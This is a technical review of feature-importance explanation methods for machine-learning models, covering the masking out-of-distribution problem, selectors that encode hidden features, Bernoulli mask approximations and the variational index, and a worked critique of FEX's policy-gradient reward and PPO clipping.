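*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) describes a simple case in which a language model is trained to label single words as positive or negative, and its predictions are explained by replacing each word with a mask token. Every explanation compares the model's output for the word with its output for the mask token, which never appeared in training. The output for the mask token depends largely on the random starting weights and other training choices, so the explanation does too, although people expect it to reflect what the model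 learned from data.

Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a masked copy of every example to the training data, with the same label and a random 5% to 50% of the words kept. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text data sets. When Hase and colleagues removed random words from the test inputs, the retrained models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than the ordinary ones.

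They then searched for masks with good sufficiency on both kinds of model. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's confidence when it sees only the words a mask keeps, averaged over masks that keep 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. A simple search drew random masks and kept the best. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the best masks raised the ordinary model's confidence by 1.5 points on average and lowered the retrained model's by 15.4 points. Hase and colleagues attribute the ordinary model's appearing easier to explain to its erratic responses, which make it easier to find a mask that pushes its confidence close to 0 or 1.

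Sufficiency changed little on the other data sets. But in the opposite test, which removes the important words and measures how far confidence falls, random search did worse on the retrained models every time. On the question-answering data set BoolQ, confidence fell 55.8 points for the ordinary model and 31.6 for the retrained one.

A selector trained by policy gradient learns from the same kind of reward, so it can exploit the same responses. It is less clear how well it would do so. Hase and colleagues report that a trained network did far worse than their other scoring methods in early experiments.

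Neither remedy explains the original model directly. Counterfactual Training produces a new model, so it solves the problem only if people use that model instead of the original. EVAL-X and REAL-X rely on a separate predictor, and Hase and colleagues warn that its results may not apply to the model that performs the task. The predictor can be trained on the original model's outputs instead of the true labels, which brings the explanation closer to that model, but this amounts to conditional sampling and risks crediting features the model doesn't use.

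### Selections that depend on what they hide

A selector can still hide a branching feature when the predictor can't learn a code. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding without referring to joint training. An explanation encodes if learning that the selector chose this mask changes the probability of the label for someone who already knows the kept values.

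They use an example with three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. When c is 1, the label copies a with probability 0.9, and when c is 0, it copies b with probability 0.9. A selector that may keep only one input could keep a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. Overall, a matches the label with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 when c is 1 and 0.5 when c is 0. But when this selector keeps a, the probability of a match is 0.9, because the choice of mask reveals that c is 1.

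EVAL-X uses the honest figure of 0.7, yet it still rewards this selector. The average log-probability of the label is

0.9 log 0.7 + 0.1 log 0.3 = −0.44,

compared with −0.61 for always keeping a, which encodes nothing. REAL-X maximises the same quantity, so it will learn to hide c. Keeping c as well would raise the score to −0.33, a gain of about 0.12, so a penalty above 0.12 per feature has the same effect as the limit of one input. In Jethani and colleagues' synthetic tests, REAL-X had penalties of only 0.05 to 0.1, which may be part of the reason why it always kept X11.

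Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. The guarantee does not apply when a limit on the number of features makes that score unattainable. In a simulation with such a limit, they trained REAL-X to keep one feature, and it hid the branching feature on at least 80% of inputs. In another test, each picture had four patches, and the colour of one patch decided which of two animal photographs determined the label. Limited to one patch, REAL-X kept the photograph that determined the label and hid the colour on every image.

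Checking the removed features doesn't detect this either. Liang and colleagues' remedy is to train a second predictor on the removed features and reward the selector when that predictor fails. In the example, once the mask removes a, the remaining inputs b and c carry no information about the label, so the selector would get the full reward.

Puli and colleagues propose a stricter score, STRIPE-X, which is the EVAL-X score minus a multiple of the information that the choice of mask adds about the label. On the animal pictures, EVAL-X gave −0.41 to a selector that hid the colour and −0.61 to one that always kept the same patch. STRIPE-X gave them −0.87 and −0.61, which reverses their order. Estimating the added information requires a separate trained model. If that model is poorly trained, STRIPE-X could penalise an explanation whose choice of mask adds no information about the label.

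They also found encoding in explanations written by a language model, Llama 3. The model judged short film reviews in which a second sentence sometimes contained an instruction to swap the two adjectives in the first. The prompt asked for every word behind the judgement. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

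Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, set a stricter standard: the mask must not reveal anything about the removed features either. They proved that this requires the probability of each mask to depend only on the values that the mask keeps. For a problem with ten binary features, they calculated the best accuracy such a selector could achieve at each mask size. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all exceeded it, so all three leaked information through their masks.

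Their own method, SUWR, reveals features one step at a time. Each step sees only the values revealed so far and can't withdraw any of them. The choices are discrete, so Oosterhuis and colleagues train them with REINFORCE. On Syn4 to Syn6, SUWR always kept X11. On Syn4, 20% of the features it kept were irrelevant, against 42% for REAL-X. (Jethani and colleagues had reported 10.7% for REAL-X on the same rule, so this figure varies greatly between experiments.)

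To meet this standard, SUWR must choose its first feature without seeing any of the input, so that choice can't adapt to the case. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that if a selector that meets the standard may keep only one feature, and all combinations of values are possible, its choice can't depend on the input. A single feature chosen that way would be of little use to someone who wants to know why one loan application failed, and a longer list that includes the branching features would be better.

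## Approximating a mask distribution by independent Bernoulli variables (2021–2022)

INVASE and REAL-X, unlike SUWR, choose each feature with an independent Bernoulli variable. The resulting distribution q can't reproduce a mask distribution p that keeps features A and B together half the time and otherwise removes both. It can only approximate p, and its errors depend on how we measure the distance between p and q.

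### Two ways to fit the coins

The average in a KL divergence can run over masks drawn from p or over masks drawn from q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(m) log [p(m) / q(m)]

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(m) log [q(m) / p(m)]

In the first divergence, only −Σ p(m) log q(m) depends on the coins. Since the coins are independent, log q(m) splits into one term per feature, and the sum becomes

−Σ [μ_i log λ_i + (1 − μ_i) log(1 − λ_i)],

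where μ_i is the probability that p keeps feature i. Setting the derivative to zero gives λ_i = μ_i. Each coin therefore gets exactly the right bias, however strongly p correlates the features.

In the example, this fit makes both coins fair. They keep exactly one of A and B half the time, which p never does, so the three-feature predictor's expected output is 0.4 under the coins instead of 0.5 under p. The difference of 0.1 is the extra 0.4 that A and B contribute when both are kept, beyond their separate effects, multiplied by the covariance of 0.25 between keeping A and keeping B. If the features had purely additive effects, the coins would give the exact expected output.

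The second divergence is infinite if q can produce a mask that p never does. For the divergence to be finite, q must never keep one feature and remove the other. Because the variables are independent, q must either always keep both features or always remove both. It then produces only masks that p could produce, but it misses half of them, a failure called mode collapse.

Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, proved that this must happen whenever p mixes two clusters that always disagree on at least two features. The best q lies entirely within one cluster, and a small change in p can flip it to the other. If the probability that p keeps the pair drops from 0.51 to 0.49, the second fit changes both coins from 1 to 0, while the first fit changes them only from 0.51 to 0.49.

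The coins can also collapse when p occasionally keeps exactly one of the pair. Suppose p otherwise keeps both or neither with equal probability. Minimising the second divergence leaves the coins fair if p keeps exactly one more than 1/(1 + e²) of the time, or about 12%. Below that threshold, both coins become biased in the same direction. If p keeps exactly one 5% of the time, both coins' probabilities settle at 0.92 or both settle at 0.08.

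Despite this, the second divergence is used more often because it is easier to compute. It requires only masks drawn from q, which are easy to sample, while the first requires averages under p. Pan and colleagues' method, FEX, also approximates a distribution p with independent Bernoulli variables, but that alone does not establish whether its training minimises either divergence.

A search can approximate the first fit without sampling from p directly. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, look for the k image regions that best support a model's answer. Their method, TRACE, repeats four steps:

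1. Draw a batch of masks that each keep exactly k regions, favouring regions with high scores.
2. Run the model on each mask and set aside the masks with the highest outputs.
3. Count how often each region appears in those masks.
4. Move each region's score towards the log odds of that frequency, after blending the frequency slightly with k divided by the number of regions.

If the region choices were independent, matching these frequencies would exactly minimise KL(p ‖ q), where p draws at random from the best masks. TRACE fixes the number of regions, which makes the choices slightly dependent, so the match is only approximate. TRACE returns the best mask it has seen, so a poor fit can slow the search but isn't returned as the explanation. On RePOPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects in images, applying a single TRACE mask corrected 94% of the hallucination cases tested for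 one vision-language model and 96% for another.

### Masks weighted by their output

Bian and colleagues used the second divergence to score features. They start from a distribution that favours masks with high outputs:

p(m) = exp(f(m)/T) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(f(m)/T) over all masks and the temperature T controls how strongly p favours them. Among all distributions with the same average output, this one has the highest entropy, a measure of randomness. Bian and colleagues argue that it therefore builds in the fewest other assumptions. In the three-feature example with T = 0.2, p keeps both A and B 89% of the time, exactly one of them 9% of the time and neither 2% of the time. It keeps C half the time.

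Substituting this p into the second divergence gives

KL(q ‖ p) = log Z − [F(λ)/T + H(λ)],

where F(λ) is the expected output under the coins and H(λ) is their total entropy, −Σ [λ_i log λ_i + (1 − λ_i) log(1 − λ_i)]. Since the divergence is never negative, the expression in brackets is at most log Z. It is called the evidence lower bound, and maximising it minimises the divergence without ever computing Z.

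Multiplying the bound by T gives the expected output plus T times the entropy. This is a policy gradient objective with a bonus for randomness, like the one Williams tried. The bonus keeps the Bernoulli probabilities away from 0 and 1, so their final values can serve as graded scores.

Bian and colleagues maximise the bound with a fixed-point update instead of policy gradient. The entropy term has derivative −log[λ_i/(1 − λ_i)], so at a maximum

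λ_i = sigmoid( (1/T) ∂F/∂λ_i ).

The right-hand side depends on the other coins, so the method starts with a guess for every λ_i, applies the formula to all of them at once, and repeats. This is mean-field inference, a technique from physics in which each variable depends only on the average behaviour of the others.

The score of feature i is T log[λ_i/(1 − λ_i)], which converts the probability λ_i back into units of output. Bian and colleagues call the score at convergence the variational index. It equals ∂F/∂λ_i, the expected marginal contribution of feature i when each other feature is included independently with its fitted probability.

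For A in the example, ∂F/∂λ_A is 0.2 + 0.4 λ_B. With T = 0.2 and fair coins at the start, the updates go as follows:

| Update | λ_A and λ_B | Score of A and B | Score of C | KL(q ‖ p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.500 | – | – | 1.225 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.552 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.947 | 0.576 | 0 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.948 | 0.579 | 0 | 0.009 |

Starting from fair coins, the first update always gives the Banzhaf values. If we instead start all the coins at the same probability t, make one update, and average the resulting scores over every t from 0 to 1, we get the Shapley values. Both classical values therefore come from scores after the first update, before the procedure has converged.

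A's score rises after the first update because B is now present in most masks, so more of their joint effect counts toward A. The probability for A's coin also comes close to 0.939, the true probability that p keeps A. Minimizing the first divergence would give this value exactly. The two fits agree well here because p has only one large cluster. In every synthetic game Bian and colleagues tested, with 6, 8 or 10 players, the converged coin probabilities were closer to the true ones than probabilities computed from the Shapley or Banzhaf values.

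### Temperature and redundant features

The scores depend heavily on the temperature T. In the example, A's variational index is 0.44 at T = 1, 0.49 at T = 0.5, 0.58 at T = 0.2 and 0.60 at T = 0.1. At very high temperatures the coins stay almost fair, so the index approaches the Banzhaf value of 0.40. At low temperatures both coins' probabilities approach 1, and the index approaches 0.6, the score from removing A from the full input.

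At low temperatures, the method can have the same weakness as removing features one at a time. For a predictor that outputs 1 if at least one of two features is present and 0 otherwise, the derivative for each feature is 1 minus the other feature's λ. With T = 0.1 and both λs starting at 0.5, updating them simultaneously never converges, and both derivatives keep jumping between about 0.48 and 0.01.

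Updating the Bernoulli probabilities one at a time converges, but it gives two interchangeable features scores of 0.48 and 0.01. The objective causes this difference, not the optimisation, because these probabilities have a lower KL(q ‖ p) than any equal pair. Minimising KL(p ‖ q) would give equal scores, because p is symmetric in the two features and keeps each about two thirds of the time.

Bian and colleagues update all the Bernoulli probabilities at once, which keeps the scores of interchangeable features equal. They tried temperatures of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 and chose one at which the updates converged. This keeps the updates from jumping endlessly, but it makes the scores depend on a temperature chosen for numerical convenience.

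### Tests on income predictions

Bian and colleagues tested the index on Adult, a census data set for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They used 12 features, few enough to compute all the scores exactly. The three classifiers were boosted decision trees, logistic regression and a small neural network, with accuracies from 84% to 89%.

For individual predictions, the paper removed features in order of score and tracked how fast the predicted probability fell. The variational index usually gave the fastest fall, but the paper shows this only in plots for selected people, with no average over the data set, and the three methods are hard to tell apart in some of the plots. The index also always had the lowest KL(q ‖ p), but that is the quantity it minimises.

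The updates converged in 5 to 10 steps, with nearly all of the change in the first. For the boosted trees, the first update changed the inclusion probabilities by about 0.08 (root mean square) and the second by about 0.004. The index therefore barely differed from the Banzhaf value on this data, which explains why the two often ranked features alike. But in averages over people with high or low incomes, the index ranked marital status as the neural network's second most important feature, while both classical values ranked it third.

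With more features, each update has to estimate the derivatives from random masks, which multiplies the number of predictor runs by the number of updates. Bian and colleagues suggest drawing the masks once, with every probability set to 0.5, and reweighting the results at each update to match the current probabilities. This saves runs of the predictor, but the weights become very uneven as the probabilities move away from 0.5. If ten of them reach 0.95, 4,000 masks from the original distribution are only about as informative as 11 from the fitted one. They mention that reweighting may increase the variance and leave the question to future work.

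### Which axioms the index keeps

Bian and colleagues prove that if all the Bernoulli variables start at the same probability, the scores satisfy the null-feature, symmetry and marginalism axioms after any number of updates. Their formal definition of marginalism requires two predictors to get the same scores if every feature has the same marginal contributions in both. Such predictors differ only by a constant, so the axiom only requires that adding a constant to the output doesn't change the scores.

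H. P. Young's 1985 version requires a feature's score to depend only on its own marginal contributions, and the index violates this requirement. Suppose we add 0.3 to the example's output whenever B is present. A's marginal contributions stay the same, but the probability of including B rises faster, and A's score after the second update is 0.588 instead of 0.552.

The index also loses efficiency and additivity. Efficiency fails in the example because the scores add up to 1.16, while the output rises by only 0.8. Additivity (also called linearity) requires the scores to double when the output doubles, but with T still at 0.2, A's index rises from 0.58 to 1.20 instead of 1.16. The first update from fair coins does satisfy additivity, since it gives the Banzhaf value.

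Bian and colleagues defend the loss of efficiency with a small voting game. The features have weights 2, 1 and 1, and the output is 1 if the total weight of the features present is at least 3. Adding the first feature can change the result in three situations, and adding either of the others can change it in one. The Banzhaf values, 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, match this ratio of 3 to 1, while the Shapley values, 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, have a ratio of 4 to 1. The example is a good argument for the Banzhaf value as a measure of influence, but it has little bearing on the later updates, which change the ratio again.

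### Mask distributions that allow correlation

The more direct remedy is to let the mask variables depend on one another. Lei and colleagues did this for beer reviews with a recurrent selector, which usually learned faster than a selector with independent variables but ended only slightly more precise.

Donà and Gallinari (2021), in *Differentiable Feature Selection, a Reparameterization Approach*, correlated the choices through shared noise. They looked for a small set of pixels from which a neural network can reconstruct the whole image. Their relaxed mask is

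s = sigmoid( (Wz + b) / τ ),

where z is a short list of independent normal random numbers, and training adjusts the matrix W and the list b. Two pixels with similar rows in W respond to the same random numbers, so the mask tends to keep or remove them together. In the independent version, each pixel has its own random number.

The correlated version's reconstruction error was 5% to 56% lower than the independent version's in all nine comparisons, which covered handwritten digits, faces and climate maps at three pixel counts each. A classifier trained on the digit pixels it selected also had a lower average error, at 24.7% instead of 28.3% for 20 pixels and 4.7% instead of 5.3% for 50. A more complex version, in which other networks generate W and b, usually reconstructed images better still, but a classifier trained on its pixels had a higher average error than one trained on the independent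 version's at 30 and 50 pixels.

For testing, Donà and Gallinari used fixed masks made of the pixels with the highest inclusion probabilities and discarded the correlations, so the correlations must have helped by improving the search during training. The independent versions tended to spread low probabilities over the centre of the image without concentrating on particular pixels.

Peng, Fang and Li (2023), in *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking*, let the correlations vary with the input. A selector network outputs the inclusion probabilities and a correlation matrix. The method draws normal random numbers with those correlations and converts each one to a uniform number between 0 and 1. These uniform numbers replace the independent ones used to sample the relaxed Bernoulli variables of the Concrete distribution. This construction, a Gaussian copula, changes how the choices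 vary together without changing any inclusion probability.

Two fair coins with a correlation of 1 use the same uniform number, so the mask keeps both features or neither, exactly as p did at the start. With a correlation of 0.9, the coins agree 86% of the time.

On data with 11 independent features, the copula method found more of the relevant features than INVASE in Syn5 and Syn6, but only 86% of them in Syn2, where INVASE found them all. The more informative test used 100 correlated features and compared the method with a copy that lacked only the copula. In Syn1 to Syn3, the full method selected exactly the relevant features, while the copy missed some and also selected irrelevant ones.

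For the other three data sets, the table gives the percentage of relevant features found, then the percentage of selected features that were irrelevant. The last column gives calculated values for a selector that ignores the input and always keeps the same features, which are all those that matter under either rule except one from a group of four.

| Data set | With copula | Without copula | Same features every time |
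|---|---|---|---|
| Syn4 | 92.0 / 41.6 | 48.5 / 84.0 | 90.0 / 41.7 |
| Syn5 | 90.9 / 42.0 | 66.8 / 49.3 | 90.0 / 41.7 |
| Syn6 | 90.1 / 43.9 | 50.0 / 46.2 | 90.0 / 43.8 |

The copula clearly helped, but its results almost match those of the selector that ignores the input. It probably failed to switch between the rules, as INVASE with a curriculum seems to have done on Syn4.

On handwritten digits, the copula raised accuracy from 86.9% to 91.8% with 10 pixels and from 92.7% to 93.8% with 40. This is weaker evidence because Peng and colleagues trained the selector and predictor together. Part of the gain could come from the selector encoding the digit in its choice of pixels, which correlated choices might make easier.

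Modelling the correlations also requires computation that grows with the cube of the number of features, because the method has to factorise the correlation matrix. Peng and colleagues point to a remedy from *Self-Supervision Enhanced Feature Selection with Correlated Gates* (Lee, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2022), which is to group the correlated features and model correlations only within each group. The computation then grows linearly with the number of features, provided the largest group stays the same size.

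Generative flow networks build a mask one choice at a time and are trained to produce each finished mask with a probability proportional to its reward. *XInsight* (2023) and *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) use them to explain models that make predictions about networks of connected nodes. In the second method, the reward for a group of nodes is exp(−loss), where the loss is low if the model's prediction from those nodes matches its original one. The target distribution is Bian and colleagues' with T = 1 and the negative loss as the output, but it isn't approximated by independent Bernoulli variables, so in principle the method can represent several separate clusters of masks.

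Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024), in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, studied mixtures of normal distributions and found that minimising the KL divergence can lose clusters even when the model could represent them all. A user who wants one score per feature also has to summarise the sampled masks, most naturally by counting how often each feature appears. This gives the same inclusion probabilities as minimising KL(p ‖ q) and again discards the correlations.

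## From an exponential sum to a trained explainer (2024–2025)

Pan and colleagues presented FEX at IJCAI in 2025, after a first version in 2024. It keeps the independent Bernoulli variables and uses policy gradient to train a selector network, which they call the explainer. For each input, the explainer outputs inclusion probabilities, which are the attribution. Explaining a new input therefore takes one pass through the explainer and no runs of the predictor.

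Earlier methods already had most of these parts. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky had trained a deletion policy against a fixed classifier, and INVASE had a selector that decided whether to keep each feature by an independent random draw. Pan and colleagues contrast FEX with FastSHAP, which trains a network to approximate Shapley values and so can't be better than the scores it approximates. FEX instead defines importance as a sum over all masks and derives its reward from that definition. It keeps the predictor frozen, needs only its outputs, and sets removed features to zero.

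Pan and colleagues give no worked example, so none of the three-feature calculations come from their paper.

### Sharing the output among the kept features

Let K be the number of features that mask m keeps. If we know nothing else about which of them mattered, Pan and colleagues reason, each deserves an equal share of the output, f(m)/K. The empirical attribution of feature i is its total credit over all the masks that keep it:

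φ_i = Σ m_i · f(m)/K,

with the sum running over all 2^N masks. The three-feature predictor gives these shares:

| Mask (A, B, C) | Output f(m) | K | Share f(m)/K | Share divided by 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 010 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 011 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 101 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 110 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
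| 111 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

A gets 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.45 + 0.30 = 1.2, B also gets 1.2, and C gets 0.7. The table leaves out the empty mask, which keeps no features, because its share would be 0.1 divided by zero. φ_i can be defined without this mask, but the training reward has to cover it, and Pan and colleagues give no rule for doing so.

C is a null feature, yet it scores more than half as much as A because, as in RISE, a feature gets credit for outputs that other features produced. The scores also fail efficiency, since they add up to 3.1, the sum of the outputs over all seven masks, while the output rises by only 0.8. Adding 0.1 to every output would raise each score by 0.23.

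The ranking is more reliable than the scores. If j is a null feature, the definition implies

φ_i − φ_j = Σ Δ_i(m) / (s + 1),

where m runs over the masks of the features other than i and j, s is the number of features that m keeps, and Δ_i(m) is the marginal contribution of i. (The paper doesn't derive this.) For A and C the two terms are 0.2 and 0.6/2, which add up to the difference of 0.5. So a feature whose marginal contributions are all positive always ranks above a null feature, and one whose contributions are all negative ranks below it. What a user can't tell from a score of 0.7 is that the feature does nothing.

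### The sum as an average mask

Let A(x) be the total of the shares over all masks, which is 1.75 in the example. Dividing each share by this total gives the probabilities in the last column of the table:

p(m) = f(m) / (A(x) · K).

The average mask under p is then the empirical attribution up to scale:

E_p[m_i] = φ_i / A(x).

This is exact and gives 0.69 each for A and B and 0.40 for C. The three averages add up to 1.77, the average number of features that p keeps. Dividing by A(x) doesn't change the ranking of features within an input, but it does affect comparisons between inputs, because A(x) differs between them.

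On images, these averages barely differ from patch to patch. Nearly all masks of 196 patches keep roughly half of them, so dividing by K changes the relative weights little. The ranking is therefore close to the one RISE would give if it kept each patch with probability 1/2. If each patch adds the same amount to an output that rises from 0.1 for the empty image to 0.9 for the full one, the average under p is 0.4995 for every patch, and a patch with no effect would score only about 0.002 less. A network that reproduced the averages exactly would separate useful patches from useless ones only in the third decimal place.

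### From the averages to a reward

No one can compute p for an image, because A(x) is a sum over 2^N masks. Pan and colleagues therefore replace p with a distribution q of independent Bernoulli variables whose inclusion probabilities come from the network g:

λ = g(x).

The average mask under q is λ, so if q had the same averages as p, the network's output would be the attribution. Mask entries are independent under q, so q can't reproduce the correlations in p, but it can match the averages exactly. The q that minimises KL(p ‖ q) does match them.

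To train the network, Pan and colleagues use the share as the reward, since it is proportional to p(m) and doesn't require A(x):

c(m) = f(m)/K.

They then maximise its expected value under q,

J(λ) = E_q[f(m)/K].

They argue that an expectation is "primarily influenced by regions of the probability distribution with high density", so q should place its masks where p is high. Maximising J moves q towards such masks, but the maximisation doesn't stop when the averages match, because J doesn't measure how close q is to p.

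### Why the maximum is a single mask

Like any expected reward under independent coins, J is linear in each λ_i when the others are held fixed, so a single mask, the one with the largest share, always attains its maximum. In the example, that mask keeps A and B and removes C, for a reward of 0.45. The best inclusion probabilities for A, B and C are then 1, 1 and 0, while the averages under p are 0.69, 0.69 and 0.40. If training reached this maximum, it would miss the quantity that FEX was designed to approximate.

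Pan and colleagues' argument would hold if p put nearly all its probability on one mask, because the mode and the average would then almost coincide. Here the most probable mask has a probability of only 26%. For an image in which a typical mask has an output of about 0.5, A(x) is about 5 × 10^56, so no mask can have a probability above about 2 × 10^−57. The most probable mask then contributes almost nothing to the average, which comes from an enormous number of masks, each with a tiny probability.

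Their argument does describe the start of training well. With every λ_i at 1/2, the slope of J is

∂J/∂λ_i = [A(x) / 2^(N−2)] · (E_p[m_i] − 1/2).

This formula isn't in the paper, but it follows from splitting the masks into those that keep i and those that remove it. The first step therefore moves each inclusion probability towards its average under p, in proportion to the remaining distance. If the empty mask has zero reward, the slopes in the example are +0.16 for A and B and −0.09 for C. The null feature's inclusion probability falls even though keeping it doesn't harm the output, because keeping it divides the same output among more features.

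With small steps along the exact gradient, λ_A and λ_B then reach 0.69 when λ_C is at 0.37, close to their targets, the averages under p. Nothing in J keeps them there, and they continue to 1, 1 and 0. Stopping early could therefore give a good approximation, but choosing when to stop would require already knowing the averages.

Which features does the best mask keep? Adding a feature to a mask that keeps K features raises the reward only if

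Δ_i(m) > f(m)/K,

so the feature's marginal contribution has to exceed the current output per feature. This condition works like INVASE's penalty on the size of the mask, except that the penalty adjusts itself and the user has no setting to control it. Adding B to A increases the output by 0.6, well above 0.3, and adding C increases it by nothing.

For images, the implied penalty can be severe. Suppose 20 patches show the object clearly and give an output of 0.9, while one of them alone gives 0.05. The reward is 0.045 for the 20 patches and 0.05 for the single patch. The reward may therefore favour nearly blank images, which are very unlike the ones the frozen predictor was trained on.

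Redundant features are also a problem, because two features with identical effects can get opposite scores. Suppose the output is 1 when at least one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. Each feature then has an average of 0.6 under p, but maximizing the reward keeps one and removes the other, because the reward is half as large when both are kept. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky's smallest deletions have the same flaw.

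The way the reward handles the empty mask can also change the answer. Programmers often avoid division by zero by adding a small number to the denominator, but adding 0.001 to K would give the empty mask in the example a reward of 100, and all three probabilities would fall to 0. When all 196 inclusion probabilities are 0.5, an empty mask almost never occurs. If training reduces them all to 0.01, 14% of the masks are empty, so the rule for empty masks needs to be explicit.

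### Rewards that would match p

A different reward would make the training objective fit p. The divergence expands in the same way as for Bian and colleagues' target:

KL(q ‖ p) = log A(x) − E_q[log(f(m)/K)] − H(q),

where H(q) is the entropy of the mask distribution. Minimising KL(q ‖ p) is therefore the same as maximising the expected logarithm of the share plus the entropy, each with weight 1.

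This is a special case of a standard result, which *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives from a single equation. The distribution that maximises the expected reward r plus β times the entropy is proportional to exp(r/β). With r = log(f/K) and β = 1, this distribution is proportional to f/K, so it is p. With FEX's actual reward, r = f/K, it is proportional to exp(f/(βK)), which is a different distribution for every β.

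The table compares the two rewards on the example. The logarithm is defined only for positive rewards, so the last row uses 0.1 for the empty mask, as if it kept one feature, instead of the zero used in the other rows.

| Objective | λ_A and λ_B | λ_C |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 1 | 0 |
| Expected share + 0.00001 × entropy | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Expected share + 0.2 × entropy | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Expected share + 1 × entropy | 0.54 | 0.48 |
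| Expected log share + 1 × entropy | 0.65 | 0.38 |

With 0.1 for the empty mask, the exact averages under p are 0.65, 0.65 and 0.38, which match the last row to two decimal places. The weight of 0.2 also gives averages close to the original ones, but only because it happens to suit this predictor. Pan and colleagues used the weight in the second row.

A similar problem arises with language models, where training with a reward for harmless text can make a model repeat one nonsensical but harmless sentence. *TMPO* (2026), on training image generators, explains this collapse with an identity. If the target distribution is proportional to exp(R) for a reward R, the expected reward under a distribution q is a constant minus the KL divergence from q to the target, minus the entropy of q. Maximising the expected reward therefore minimises the sum of the divergence and the entropy, and both terms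 favour concentrating q on a few outcomes.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, compare reward maximisation with methods that aim at a chosen distribution. One of those methods would suit FEX exactly. It divides the reward by the probability that the current policy gives to the sample, and treats the result as a fixed number when computing the gradient. For a mask the update is

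E_q[ (c(m)/q(m)) · (m_i − λ_i) ] = φ_i − A(x) λ_i,

which is zero when λ_i = φ_i / A(x). This minimises KL(p ‖ q), so the network's outputs would converge to the averages under p, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.40 in the example. As Korbak and colleagues point out, this method doesn't maximise its apparent reward. The expected value of c/q is A(x) whatever the policy does.

When the coins are fair, every mask has the same q(m), so this update and FEX's differ only in scale. Once the coins change, the updates differ in more than scale, because dividing by q(m) gives less weight to masks that have become common.

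The division also adds noise when the inclusion probabilities are far from 1/2. With 196 patches, each with a probability of 0.6 or 0.4, correcting back to fair coins takes about 3,000 times as many masks for the same precision. This would rarely matter for the exact averages, which stay close to 1/2 on images. One could instead draw all the masks with fair coins and train the network to predict each mask's digits, weighting each mask by its share. This would avoid reinforcement learning, but the network would have to learn differences of about 0.002. FEX's objective pushes the scores further apart, which may help it rank patches even though the scores no longer approximate φ.

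### The value network

Pan and colleagues describe their training in reinforcement learning terms. The input is the state, a mask is an action, and q is the policy. A trajectory is a sequence of T masks for the same input, and its return is the masks' average reward. Their main runs used five masks per trajectory.

Since a mask changes neither the input nor the later masks, the trajectory is really a batch of independent draws. The calculation confirms this. The expected return after choosing m first is

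[c(m) + (T − 1) E_q[c]] / T,

and the expected return before choosing it is E_q[c]. The difference, called the advantage, is

[c(m) − E_q[c]] / T.

The later masks cancel out, leaving the advantage, which is the reward minus its average, the baseline. The score-function estimator uses the advantage as its weight and gives the gradient of J.

A second network v(x), the value network, learns to predict that average by minimising the squared error

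L_v = average of (c(m) − v(x))².

Because v(x) does not depend on the mask, using it as a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, even when v(x) is very inaccurate. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*. In their general analysis, the bias from an inaccurate value network disappears when a task has only one step.

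Subtracting a good prediction of the reward greatly reduces the noise. In the example with fair coins, the average reward is 0.22, and subtracting it lowers the variance of one mask's estimate for A from 0.0148 to 0.0029. On images, the value network's predictions must be more accurate because the rewards are tiny. A mask that keeps 98 patches and gives an output of 0.5 has a reward of 0.005, so a prediction that is off by 0.1 adds far more noise than a perfect one would remove.

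### Clipping the updates

A large update based on a few noisy masks can ruin a policy. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues adopt a rule from proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed for tasks such as simulated robots and video games. PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples. To correct for samples that came from an older policy, it multiplies each sample's advantage by the ratio

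r(m) = q(m) / q_old(m),

which says how much more likely the mask has become since the old policy drew it. The clipped objective is the average of

min( r(m) · Adv, clip(r(m), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Adv ),

where Adv is the advantage and clip moves r(m) to the nearer end of the range if it lies outside. With ε = 0.2, a mask with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio passes 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stops once its ratio drops below 0.8. The minimum leaves the gradient in place when a change has gone the wrong way, so later steps can undo it.

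Schulman and colleagues tested the rule on seven simulated robots, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without clipping, the average score was −0.39. With the clipping parameter ε at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, it was 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70. Using a penalty on the KL divergence between the old and new policies instead of clipping gave an average of at most 0.74.

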